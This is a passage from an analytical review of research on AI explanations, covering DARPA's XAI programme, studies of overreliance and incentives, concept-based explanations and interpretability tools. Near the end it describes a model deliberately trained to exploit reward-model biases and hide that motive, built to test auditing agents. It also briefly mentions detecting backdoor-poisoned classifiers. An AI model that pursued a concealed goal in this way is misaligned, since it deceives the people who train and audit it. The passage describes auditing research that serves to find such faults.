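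Seven trainee radiologists and one medical student took part. They diagnosed an x-ray themselves, then saw the four examples with heatmaps, followed by the AI's heatmap for the original x-ray, and predicted the AI's diagnosis. On average they predicted six out of eight correctly, and nobody got fewer than five. The AI was wrong on half of these x-rays, so a perfect diagnostician who assumed that the AI was always right would have predicted only four correctly.

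The participants were clearly not just assuming that the AI shared their own diagnoses. But each heatmap showed the AI's estimated probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, and the AI calculated its diagnosis from those estimates. A participant could therefore have worked out much of the AI's diagnosis from the heatmap without learning anything from the examples. The study had no group that made predictions without explanations.

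Next, participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar x-rays. Each of the eight people judged 16 x-rays, half with examples and heatmaps and half with only a heatmap of the x-ray itself.

| Decision | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 46 | 25 |
| Did not certify | 18 | 39 |

The eight participants certified the AI in 72% of the cases where it was right and 39% of those where it was wrong, which Folke and colleagues describe as appropriate trust. The examples made no reliable difference, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. In 16 of the 25 cases where participants certified a wrong diagnosis, one reason they gave was that they agreed with it.

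Agreement with the diagnoses could also explain most of the good decisions. A competent radiologist who ignored the explanations and certified every diagnosis they agreed with would approve more right answers than wrong ones. The table is therefore evidence that the participants could judge x-rays, but weak evidence that the explanations improved their trust.

### Small gains from fixed explanations

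Raytheon BBN's team tested a different kind of explanation, a short list of rules about when a system would correctly answer questions about photographs. The researchers wrote the rules after exploring the system's results. According to the rules, it was almost always right when the answer was a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong when it had to read letters or numbers. It could usually answer "how many" questions only if the answer was two, or sometimes one. Online participants then predicted whether the system would answer new questions correctly. Those who could see the rules were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who could not. The difference was statistically significant but small, even though the rules stayed on the screen.

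Explanations were more useful for teaching people about the world. In another of the team's experiments, people learned to tell similar species of bird apart. When they made a mistake, some saw which small region would have to change for the AI to classify the picture as the other species. This group later identified 78.8% of new birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for people who had seen ordinary heatmaps and 71.1% for people who had seen no explanation. The experiment tested what people learned about birds, so it doesn't show that they understood the AI any better.

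Ferguson and colleagues came to think that explanations work best when users can act on them. In one study, a system that follows directions through a building showed people five routes it might take, and they picked the one that best matched the directions. The system's score for following the directions rose from 60.2% to 69.0%. Always picking the best of the five routes would have given 84.6%.

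Letting users intervene did not always help. In another experiment, people tried to improve an aircraft detector by choosing which of five features should count against a match. They chose a helpful feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but their wrong choices reduced performance so much that the detector's average F1 score changed by only 0.006.

*Explaining autonomous drones* describes a PARC study in which users had to choose the better of two AI-controlled drones for delivering supplies in mountains. Explanations shown after each decision had only a small effect on their ability to choose.

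The Charles River team (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. They also found that people formed wildly wrong mental models of AI systems and often held on to them. If an agent's behaviour follows no stable pattern, a clear explanation may even encourage a wrong model by suggesting a pattern that will not hold in the next situation.

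### The programme's published lessons

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by the programme's later manager (Turek, 2021), gives the total number of participants as about 12,700. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked through a study on their own, often online.

Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions. Preference matters for adoption, but Buçinca and colleagues found that it is a poor guide to understanding.

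A task must also be hard enough for an explanation to help, as the four easy decisions in Oregon State's game illustrate. The same study supports Turek's warning that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation can reduce performance. Explanations are therefore useful in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the user needs help but still has enough time and attention to study the explanation.

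Turek also says that explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are especially valuable in unusual cases. This may depend on the kind of explanation. Folke and colleagues mention earlier work with non-experts in which heatmaps helped people detect the AI's errors, while examples helped them recognise when it was right. A system that showed only examples might therefore help users least when the AI was wrong.

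Turek notes that the measures can change over time, so one session may not predict how people will use a system after months of experience. In the University of California, Berkeley's work on self-driving cars, letting users give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Berkeley's researchers also found that the advice made the cars safer, so users had some reason for the extra trust.

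Explanation tools also helped people who build or check AI systems. Carnegie Mellon University developed one for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to misclassify pictures that contain a certain pattern. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than existing automated detectors. The comparison does not show how much the tool contributed and how much the person did, but the task has a checkable answer, which many studies of trust lack.

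### How far the results can be compared

The Naval Research Laboratory supplied a common template, but in the first phase each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiments. In the second phase, developers and the evaluator were to choose the problems together. A team naturally picks a problem that suits its method. If one team's explanations improve bird identification by 8 points and another's improve predictions about a question-answering system by 2.5 points, the difference could come from the explanations, the task, the participants or the measure.

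The total of 12,700 participants is therefore less informative than it sounds. It combines many separate experiments, and even the main published ones used only some of the template's conditions:

| Study | No explanation | Partial explanation | Full explanation | Best existing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, strategy game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Khanna and colleagues, finding faults | No | No | Yes | No |
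| Folke and colleagues, predicting diagnoses | No | No | Yes | No |
| Folke and colleagues, certifying diagnoses | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ferguson and colleagues, rules about success | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A military buyer would first want to know whether people do better with an explainable system than with the one they would otherwise use. These experiments cannot show this because none included the best existing system without explanations. Several also recruited students or online volunteers instead of analysts and operators. The radiology study did use experts, but its small size shows how hard they are to recruit.

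A fairer comparison within each test area would give several teams' explanations for the same model to the same kind of user, with the same task and measures. This would separate the quality of an explanation from the choice of problem. Comparing across areas would be difficult, since a way of explaining a drone's flight plan may make no sense for a photograph.

### Later defence research

The second half of Turek's presentation covers decisions with no agreed right answer, such as those where every option causes harm. Accuracy cannot measure performance on these, so Turek proposes giving an AI and a group of trusted human decision-makers the same scenarios and measuring how closely their responses match. A high score would show that the AI tends to choose as those people do, but not that a user understands why, so the measure could complement tests of explanations but not replace them.

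The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) still listed the explainable AI programme among relevant projects after the programme ended. Its project page, *XAI* (2022), states that autonomous systems' inability to explain their actions currently limits their effectiveness.

Research at the defence company RTX also addressed the problem of shared meaning that PARC had worked on. In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli (2022) considers software that identifies military targets and argues that existing explanation methods do not make it transparent enough. Stramandinoli proposes building a simpler, readable model that stands in for the original, then aligning the meaning of its explanations with how operators interpret them. Operators should then be able to tell when to have more confidence in a result and when to override it.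 Testing this would require showing them both correct and incorrect identifications, and checking that the explanations lead them to override more of the incorrect ones without rejecting more of the correct ones.

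## Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can teach a user how a system behaves without improving the user's decisions. DARPA's teams mostly found small gains from fixed explanations. Other researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people decide with an AI's help. In a typical experiment, a person sees a case, the AI's recommendation and perhaps an explanation, and then makes the final decision.

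### Appropriate reliance and complementary performance

Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is the more common failure. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as accepting advice when the person's own judgement would have led to a better outcome. Underreliance means rejecting good advice.

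A person and an AI achieve complementary performance if they are more accurate together than either is alone. If together they are more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone, removing the person would make the decisions more accurate, although there may be legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved.

Suppose an AI sorts 100 photographs into bicycles and wheelchairs and gets 80 right. People working alone get 76 right. With the AI's advice, they decide as follows:

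| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 78% | 88% |
| Joint accuracy | 82% | 82% |

Performance is complementary in both columns, since 82% is higher than 76% and 80%. The explanations raise agreement by ten points, but people accept five more right answers and five more wrong ones, so accuracy stays the same. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, and Δ*r* and Δ*w* are the increases in the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept, then for a choice between two answers

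change in joint accuracy = *p*Δ*r* − (1 − *p*)Δ*w*.

Here that is 0.8 × 6.25 − 0.2 × 25 = 0 points. With a more accurate AI, the first term has more weight, so explanations could improve decisions just by making people agree with it more often, even if people were no better at spotting its mistakes.

### The average result

The most recent meta-analysis, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

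The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link when the comparison is with the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. One would expect this pattern if explanations mainly made people agree more with an AI that was often better than they were. The evidence is only suggestive, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons.

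*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis, covered 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers, mostly with older kinds of AI. Its findings were similar. Humans and AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure.

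Which partner was better alone mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and only 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its advice.

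### Transparent models and unnoticed mistakes

Some older experiments show in more detail how explanations can fail. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a model. The model multiplied each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. One version of the model used two features and another used eight, but both predicted the same price for all but one of the apartments.

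People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The final apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the model's mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the amount added per bathroom had enough information to spot the problem, yet they corrected the price less than people who could not see it. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

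### Explanations that persuade

Several studies had reported that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people classified 51% of hotel reviews correctly on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone classified 87% correctly. Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

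The researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer and, in some groups, the words that supported the other answer too. For the logic questions, they were short arguments written by a person.

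On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words supporting its answer scored 88%. On all three tasks, people working with the AI scored higher than either did alone, but adding explanations never significantly improved accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This did not happen on book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes.

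The likely reason is that an explanation of the AI's answer is also an argument for it, and so can persuade people even when the answer is wrong. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people accepted explained claims even when the explanations were wrong. To counter this, they tried also explaining the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in uncertain cases but were no more accurate, which would also have required them to work out when the AI was wrong.

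Persuasion explains the apartment results less well, because a list of amounts gives no reason to favor any particular price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect instead that the extra numbers overwhelmed people and distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms.

### The cost of checking

Even someone whom explanations do not persuade may accept bad advice because checking it takes effort. Holstein and colleagues show this with a simple model. A person earns γ for a right decision and loses β for a wrong one. They can accept the AI's answer, which is right with probability *P*_AI, or solve the case themselves, which costs effort λ and gives the right answer with probability *P*_H. Accepting pays more on average, or at least as much, when

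*P*_AI γ − (1 − *P*_AI)β ≥ *P*_H γ − (1 − *P*_H)β − λ,

which simplifies to

*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a right decision earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses 4 pence, and the effort of solving a case alone counts as a loss of 1 penny. That effort is 1/10 of the 10-pence difference between a right and a wrong decision, so someone who would be right 85% of the time alone should accept any advice that is at least 75% likely to be right. If the AI is 78% likely to be right, accepting its answer earns 3.8 pence on average, while solving the case alone earns 3.5 after subtracting the effort. The person overrelies on the AI, but is behaving rationally and knows exactly how reliable it is. If the gain and loss were ten times larger and the effort stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 84% and the person would solve the case alone.

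Holstein and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change people's incentives, not to improve explanations. But their formula implies that explanations could also help if they made advice easy to verify, though their experiment did not include explanations and so did not test this. If an AI outlines a pedal in a photograph that it has labelled "bicycle", a user can check the evidence quickly, which lowers λ. A list of 40 weighted features could take longer to check than the photograph itself. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations did reduce overreliance and improve decisions.

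### Explanations that users do not want

Users may also ignore an explanation because they do not want it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies Sharot and Sunstein's theory that people seek information if they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. They often misjudge all three effects. Someone planning their finances with an AI might skip the section on its limitations because it would make them anxious. Someone who has used an assistant for weeks might skip its explanations because they think they already know how it works.

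Too much interest in explanations can also be a problem. A user might keep asking why a system forecasts a bad outcome because they believe the answer will help them prevent it, even though they can't. Beretta and Rinzivillo expect these problems to matter most for AI agents that carry out long tasks, where an explanation of every step could stop the user from getting anything done.

Their position paper has no new data. The theory could explain why an explanation has no effect, but it explains less well why explanations made people in Bansal and colleagues' experiments accept more wrong answers. Those people must have noticed the explanations, even if they did not examine them closely.

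### How pay affects the results

If the effort of checking causes overreliance, paying people to think should reduce it. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. The researchers divided them into three groups of 60 with different pay:

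| Pay for each right answer | Advice accepted outright | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Pay had a large effect on reliance but very little on accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain in the last row as statistically significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. People in the last row's group also worked more slowly, so they gave roughly 15 right answers each, compared with 16 in the first group.

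In 45% of the second group's answers, the person chose to solve the image and then gave the AI's answer, compared with 17% in the first group. Some of these people may simply have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the bonus. The acceptance rates in the table therefore overstate how much independent thinking the bonuses produced.

Pay could therefore affect the results of studies on explanations too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat $2.50 in their first two experiments, so participants earned nothing extra for catching a mistake. Bansal and colleagues paid for each right answer and added a bonus for reviewers who scored above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI. Explanations still failed to improve accuracy in their study, so low pay cannot be the only reason for such results.

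Researchers rarely examine how pay influences these studies. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, most of which gave no reason for the amount they paid. Fifty-two of the studies offered bonuses, but only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results, and eight did not mention pay. The few studies that varied pay had mixed results. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust, at least over the small range it tested. Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide what behaviour they want to encourage before setting pay, and report their reasons.

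### Asking people to think first

A cheaper way to encourage thinking is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their third experiment, with 1,000 new participants. People estimated the prices of all 12 test apartments before they learned that there was a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

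weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|,

where *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ is the revised one and *m* is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5.

The average weight was about the same for the transparent two-feature model and the eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. But people who saw a model's workings were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms before the model's details could distract them. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how much practice people had, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups.

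The fourth experiment tested the idea more directly by showing some participants a note that an apartment had an unusual combination of features. Without the note, people who saw the model's workings again corrected its mistake less than those who did not. The note almost eliminated this difference, but it did not make transparency an advantage. Providing such notes also requires a program that can recognise unusual cases, which may be difficult when its designers did not expect them.

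The best explanation format may also depend on the user. In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025), people guessed locations with an AI's help, and whether a format helped them depended on their experience and openness. An average over all users could therefore hide a benefit for some.

### Fairness explanations for parole decisions

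Explanations might improve the fairness of decisions as well as their accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people about an AI's racial bias would make their own decisions fairer. The researchers asked 48 members of the public to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. The profiles came from real criminal records, which they copied across races and sexes so that each group had the same histories. A decision counted as correct if it denied parole to someone who had reoffended or granted it to someone who had not.

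Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of how biased the AI was and against whom. The researchers simulated the AI. Its advice was right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts. They measured fairness by the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates, ignoring which group the gap favoured:

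| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Average racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 60.2% | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With advice | 16 | 59.4% | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With advice and bias chart | 32 | 59.8% | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the different numbers of decisions could explain the result more simply. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points, without any bias. With 16 candidates in each group, chance gaps tend to be smaller. The last column shows the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time. This gap falls in nearly the same way as the measured gap, so the results are not good evidence that the charts reduced bias. The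 researchers concluded from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they do.

The researchers also report that 63% of decisions to deny parole were correct with the chart, compared with 45% without any help. The 45% figure is suspiciously low. Half the candidates had reoffended, so if 60% of all decisions were right, more than 55% of the denials must have been right. Averaging across people who each made very few denials may have distorted the figure.

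The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and they made the system harder to use. A better test would have participants in every condition make the same number of decisions, and would use a real model so that the charts could describe its bias truthfully. It would also need to involve people who make parole decisions for a living.

### What people learn from advice

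Most of these experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback, and three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

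When people had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn which explanations go with reliable advice. A user might learn, for example, that an AI is usually right when it highlights a pedal and often wrong when it highlights a shadow.

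The comparison is between different studies, since none of the 74 varied feedback within an experiment. Only 24 of the 370 results involved both feedback and explanations. The comparison also doesn't show that the explanations caused the better performance. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, participants learned after every review whether they were right. Those who saw explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but so did those who saw only the AI's confidence.

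People can also learn the wrong thing from explanations. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect written explanations of architectural styles made people less accurate while they worked with the AI, and that these people were also worse at recognising the styles on their own afterwards.

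## Whether named concepts help users in particular

Most of the explanations in these experiments were highlighted words, numerical weights or similar cases. Named concepts seem more promising because people explain their own judgements with words such as "wheels" and "armrests". Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people preferred concept explanations to heatmaps and examples for this reason, but few studies have tested whether concepts improve what people do.

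### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations of a scene classifier on 125 online participants. Each explanation was a list of weighted concepts. In one for "bedroom", a bed added 4.2 to the score and a sofa subtracted 1.3. Someone who notices both in a photograph gets 4.2 − 1.3 = 2.9 from them, but if they miss the bed, they get −1.3 and another scene may score higher.

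Participants ticked the concepts they could see, and a program used their ticks to score four possible scenes. The highest-scoring scene counted as their prediction of the network's answer. Another group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
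| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

With longer lists, people took more time and still missed more of the concepts. Their predictions were at most 4.8 points better than with examples. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

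The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the network's answer. A participant who ticked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100%, so participants lost about 35 points entirely through mistakes in recognising concepts. In practice, an explanation would also sometimes lead to a different answer from the network's.

Participants also chose their preferred length after seeing how often explanations of each length matched the network. Most (61%) chose 8 or 16 concepts, 21% chose 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing no more than 32. The support for this limit comes from participants' preferences, time and recognition of concepts, since their predictions were about equally accurate with 8 and 32. The bird model of Koh and colleagues uses 112 concepts, far more than this limit, but a model can use many concepts and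 show users only the few that matter most for one answer.

A short list of concepts can still mislead if the network doesn't detect them. One method explained the scene "bathroom" using toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well a classifier could learn the scene and each concept, on a scale from 0 to 100 adjusted for how common each one is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, "toilet" 39.9 and the other four concepts 18.8 or less. The median score was 7.6 for the Broden concepts and 37.5 for the scenes they were used to explain. In a bird dataset, the median was 2.3 for the concepts and 65.9 for the species.

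The researchers argue that a concept can't be a correct explanation if it is harder to learn than the class it explains. That is probably too strict, because several unreliable clues together can identify a room better than any one of them. The comparison also favoured the scenes, since the network had been trained on them, while each concept had only a simple linear classifier. Still, a user who reads "bathtub" will expect the network to detect bathtubs, which it may often fail to do.

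### Concepts beside an AI's answer

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of whether concepts help people make decisions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of two sparrow species. Each person judged ten items without learning the right answers. Those with AI support used a concept bottleneck model with six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten.

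| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

People shown concepts along with the model's answer were slightly more accurate than the model alone and clearly more accurate than people without support. Most of the gain over people without support came from seeing the model's answer. Adding concepts to the answer raised accuracy by another two to four points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

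Concepts did help people when the model was wrong about an email. People who saw only the model's answer were right 55% of the time, and those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time. Explanations should help in this way, but Bansal and colleagues found the opposite when they highlighted the words that supported an AI's answer. A list of concepts may be less persuasive because it also shows what the model failed to detect. However, each person saw only two such emails, the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.047), and the sparrow study did not find a significant benefit of this kind.

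About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow study, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. The researchers conclude that concepts help when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and users actively engage with them.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. People who change concepts may be more careful in general, and the researchers could not remove less careful people from the answer-only group in the same way. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the inactive users made no difference for emails, so carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the two studies differed in several ways, including task difficulty and concept clarity, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The sparrow study also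 excluded 209 of its 551 participants, for failing attention checks or leaving the page too often, and used only photographs in which all six concepts were visible.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran a smaller experiment in which 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. With the better of two models, players who saw its concepts, such as the value of their hand, chose the recommended strategy's move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only its advice. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Each group had only 13 people. The combined gain had a *p*-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test for improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.084. But the paper's abstract reports no significant increase in accuracy. Letting players change the concepts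 brought no significant further gain.

Furby and colleagues also asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. All of them could see and change the model's concepts, so the study cannot show whether the concepts helped. But it did have experts make the corrections that Koh and colleagues had only simulated. The clinicians' changes generally left the concepts as accurate as before or more so, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered a diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model and the clinicians gave the concepts different weights. If so, correcting a medically important concept may have little effect on the model's diagnosis.

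Other user studies are less informative about decisions. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people given one method's concepts correctly inferred a classifier's output for 98.3% of beer reviews and 86.7% of news items, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% when given a rival method's concepts. Participants could see the explanations as they answered, so these scores provide little evidence of what they learned. For *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers rated whether pictures of a concept had a recognisable meaning. Showing which parts of the pictures mattered made some unclear concepts easier to recognise, which is only a first step towards using them.

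### Auditors looking for a hidden goal

Auditors are users who look for faults in a model instead of taking its advice. They may be researchers or, increasingly, AI agents. To compare auditing tools, researchers plant a fault in a model and see which tools help auditors find it.

Marks and colleagues built such a model in 2025 from Claude Haiku 3.5. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its training began with documents about an invented study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the invented study claimed that reward models score recipes with chocolate higher. An auditor wins by discovering that the model's various odd behaviors share the motive of exploiting these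 biases, which is harder than noticing a single behavior such as adding chocolate.

In an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues, labelled sparse autoencoder features helped AI auditors win, but only when the autoencoder's own training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the features may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. If so, they would be of little use when a fault has no obvious source in the training data.

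For their own 2026 test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) only on general text. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use different combinations of tools. According to Anthropic, agents with the NLA but no access to the training data found the motive 12–15% of the time. Agents without the NLA found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

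The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. Its labels identified single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not what the habits had in common. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found either, but it did connect a habit to the motive, because its descriptions sometimes mentioned "known reward model biases" while the model was writing a recipe.

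The NLA still helped agents that could search all of the training data. But when agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

An improvement from under 3% to at least 12% is large, though the agents with the NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The test also favoured the NLA, whose starting weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and explanations from an NLA for a later layer did not mention reward models. A real auditor would not know in advance which layer to read. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules undervalued it. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and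 interprets the results cautiously.

### What a reader of the transcript already knows

Suppose a network calls a photograph of a bicycle with a child seat "wheelchair", and a tool reports that its "armrests" unit was active. A user who sees this label might blame the child seat, but so might someone who saw only the photograph and the wrong answer. If people with the label and people without it each explain 80% of such mistakes correctly, the label has added nothing, even if it is accurate. To measure what the label adds, a study has to include people who see the same input and output without it.

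Many tests of NLAs don't compare a judge that sees the descriptions with one that reads the text itself. In the evaluation by Lek and colleagues, a judge model that saw only descriptions from Anthropic's four public NLAs picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of information, but a judge that read the text might have done as well.

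*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison. Its system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that generates random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the old names had apparently caused it.

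The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. For each claim, an AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder, up to five times per claim. The table gives each agent's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

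| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and labelled features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model, Claude Fable 5, try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

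The tools did change the agents' answers. With Opus 4.8 as the agent, the NLA reversed 10–16% of answers, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". As a result, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had none.

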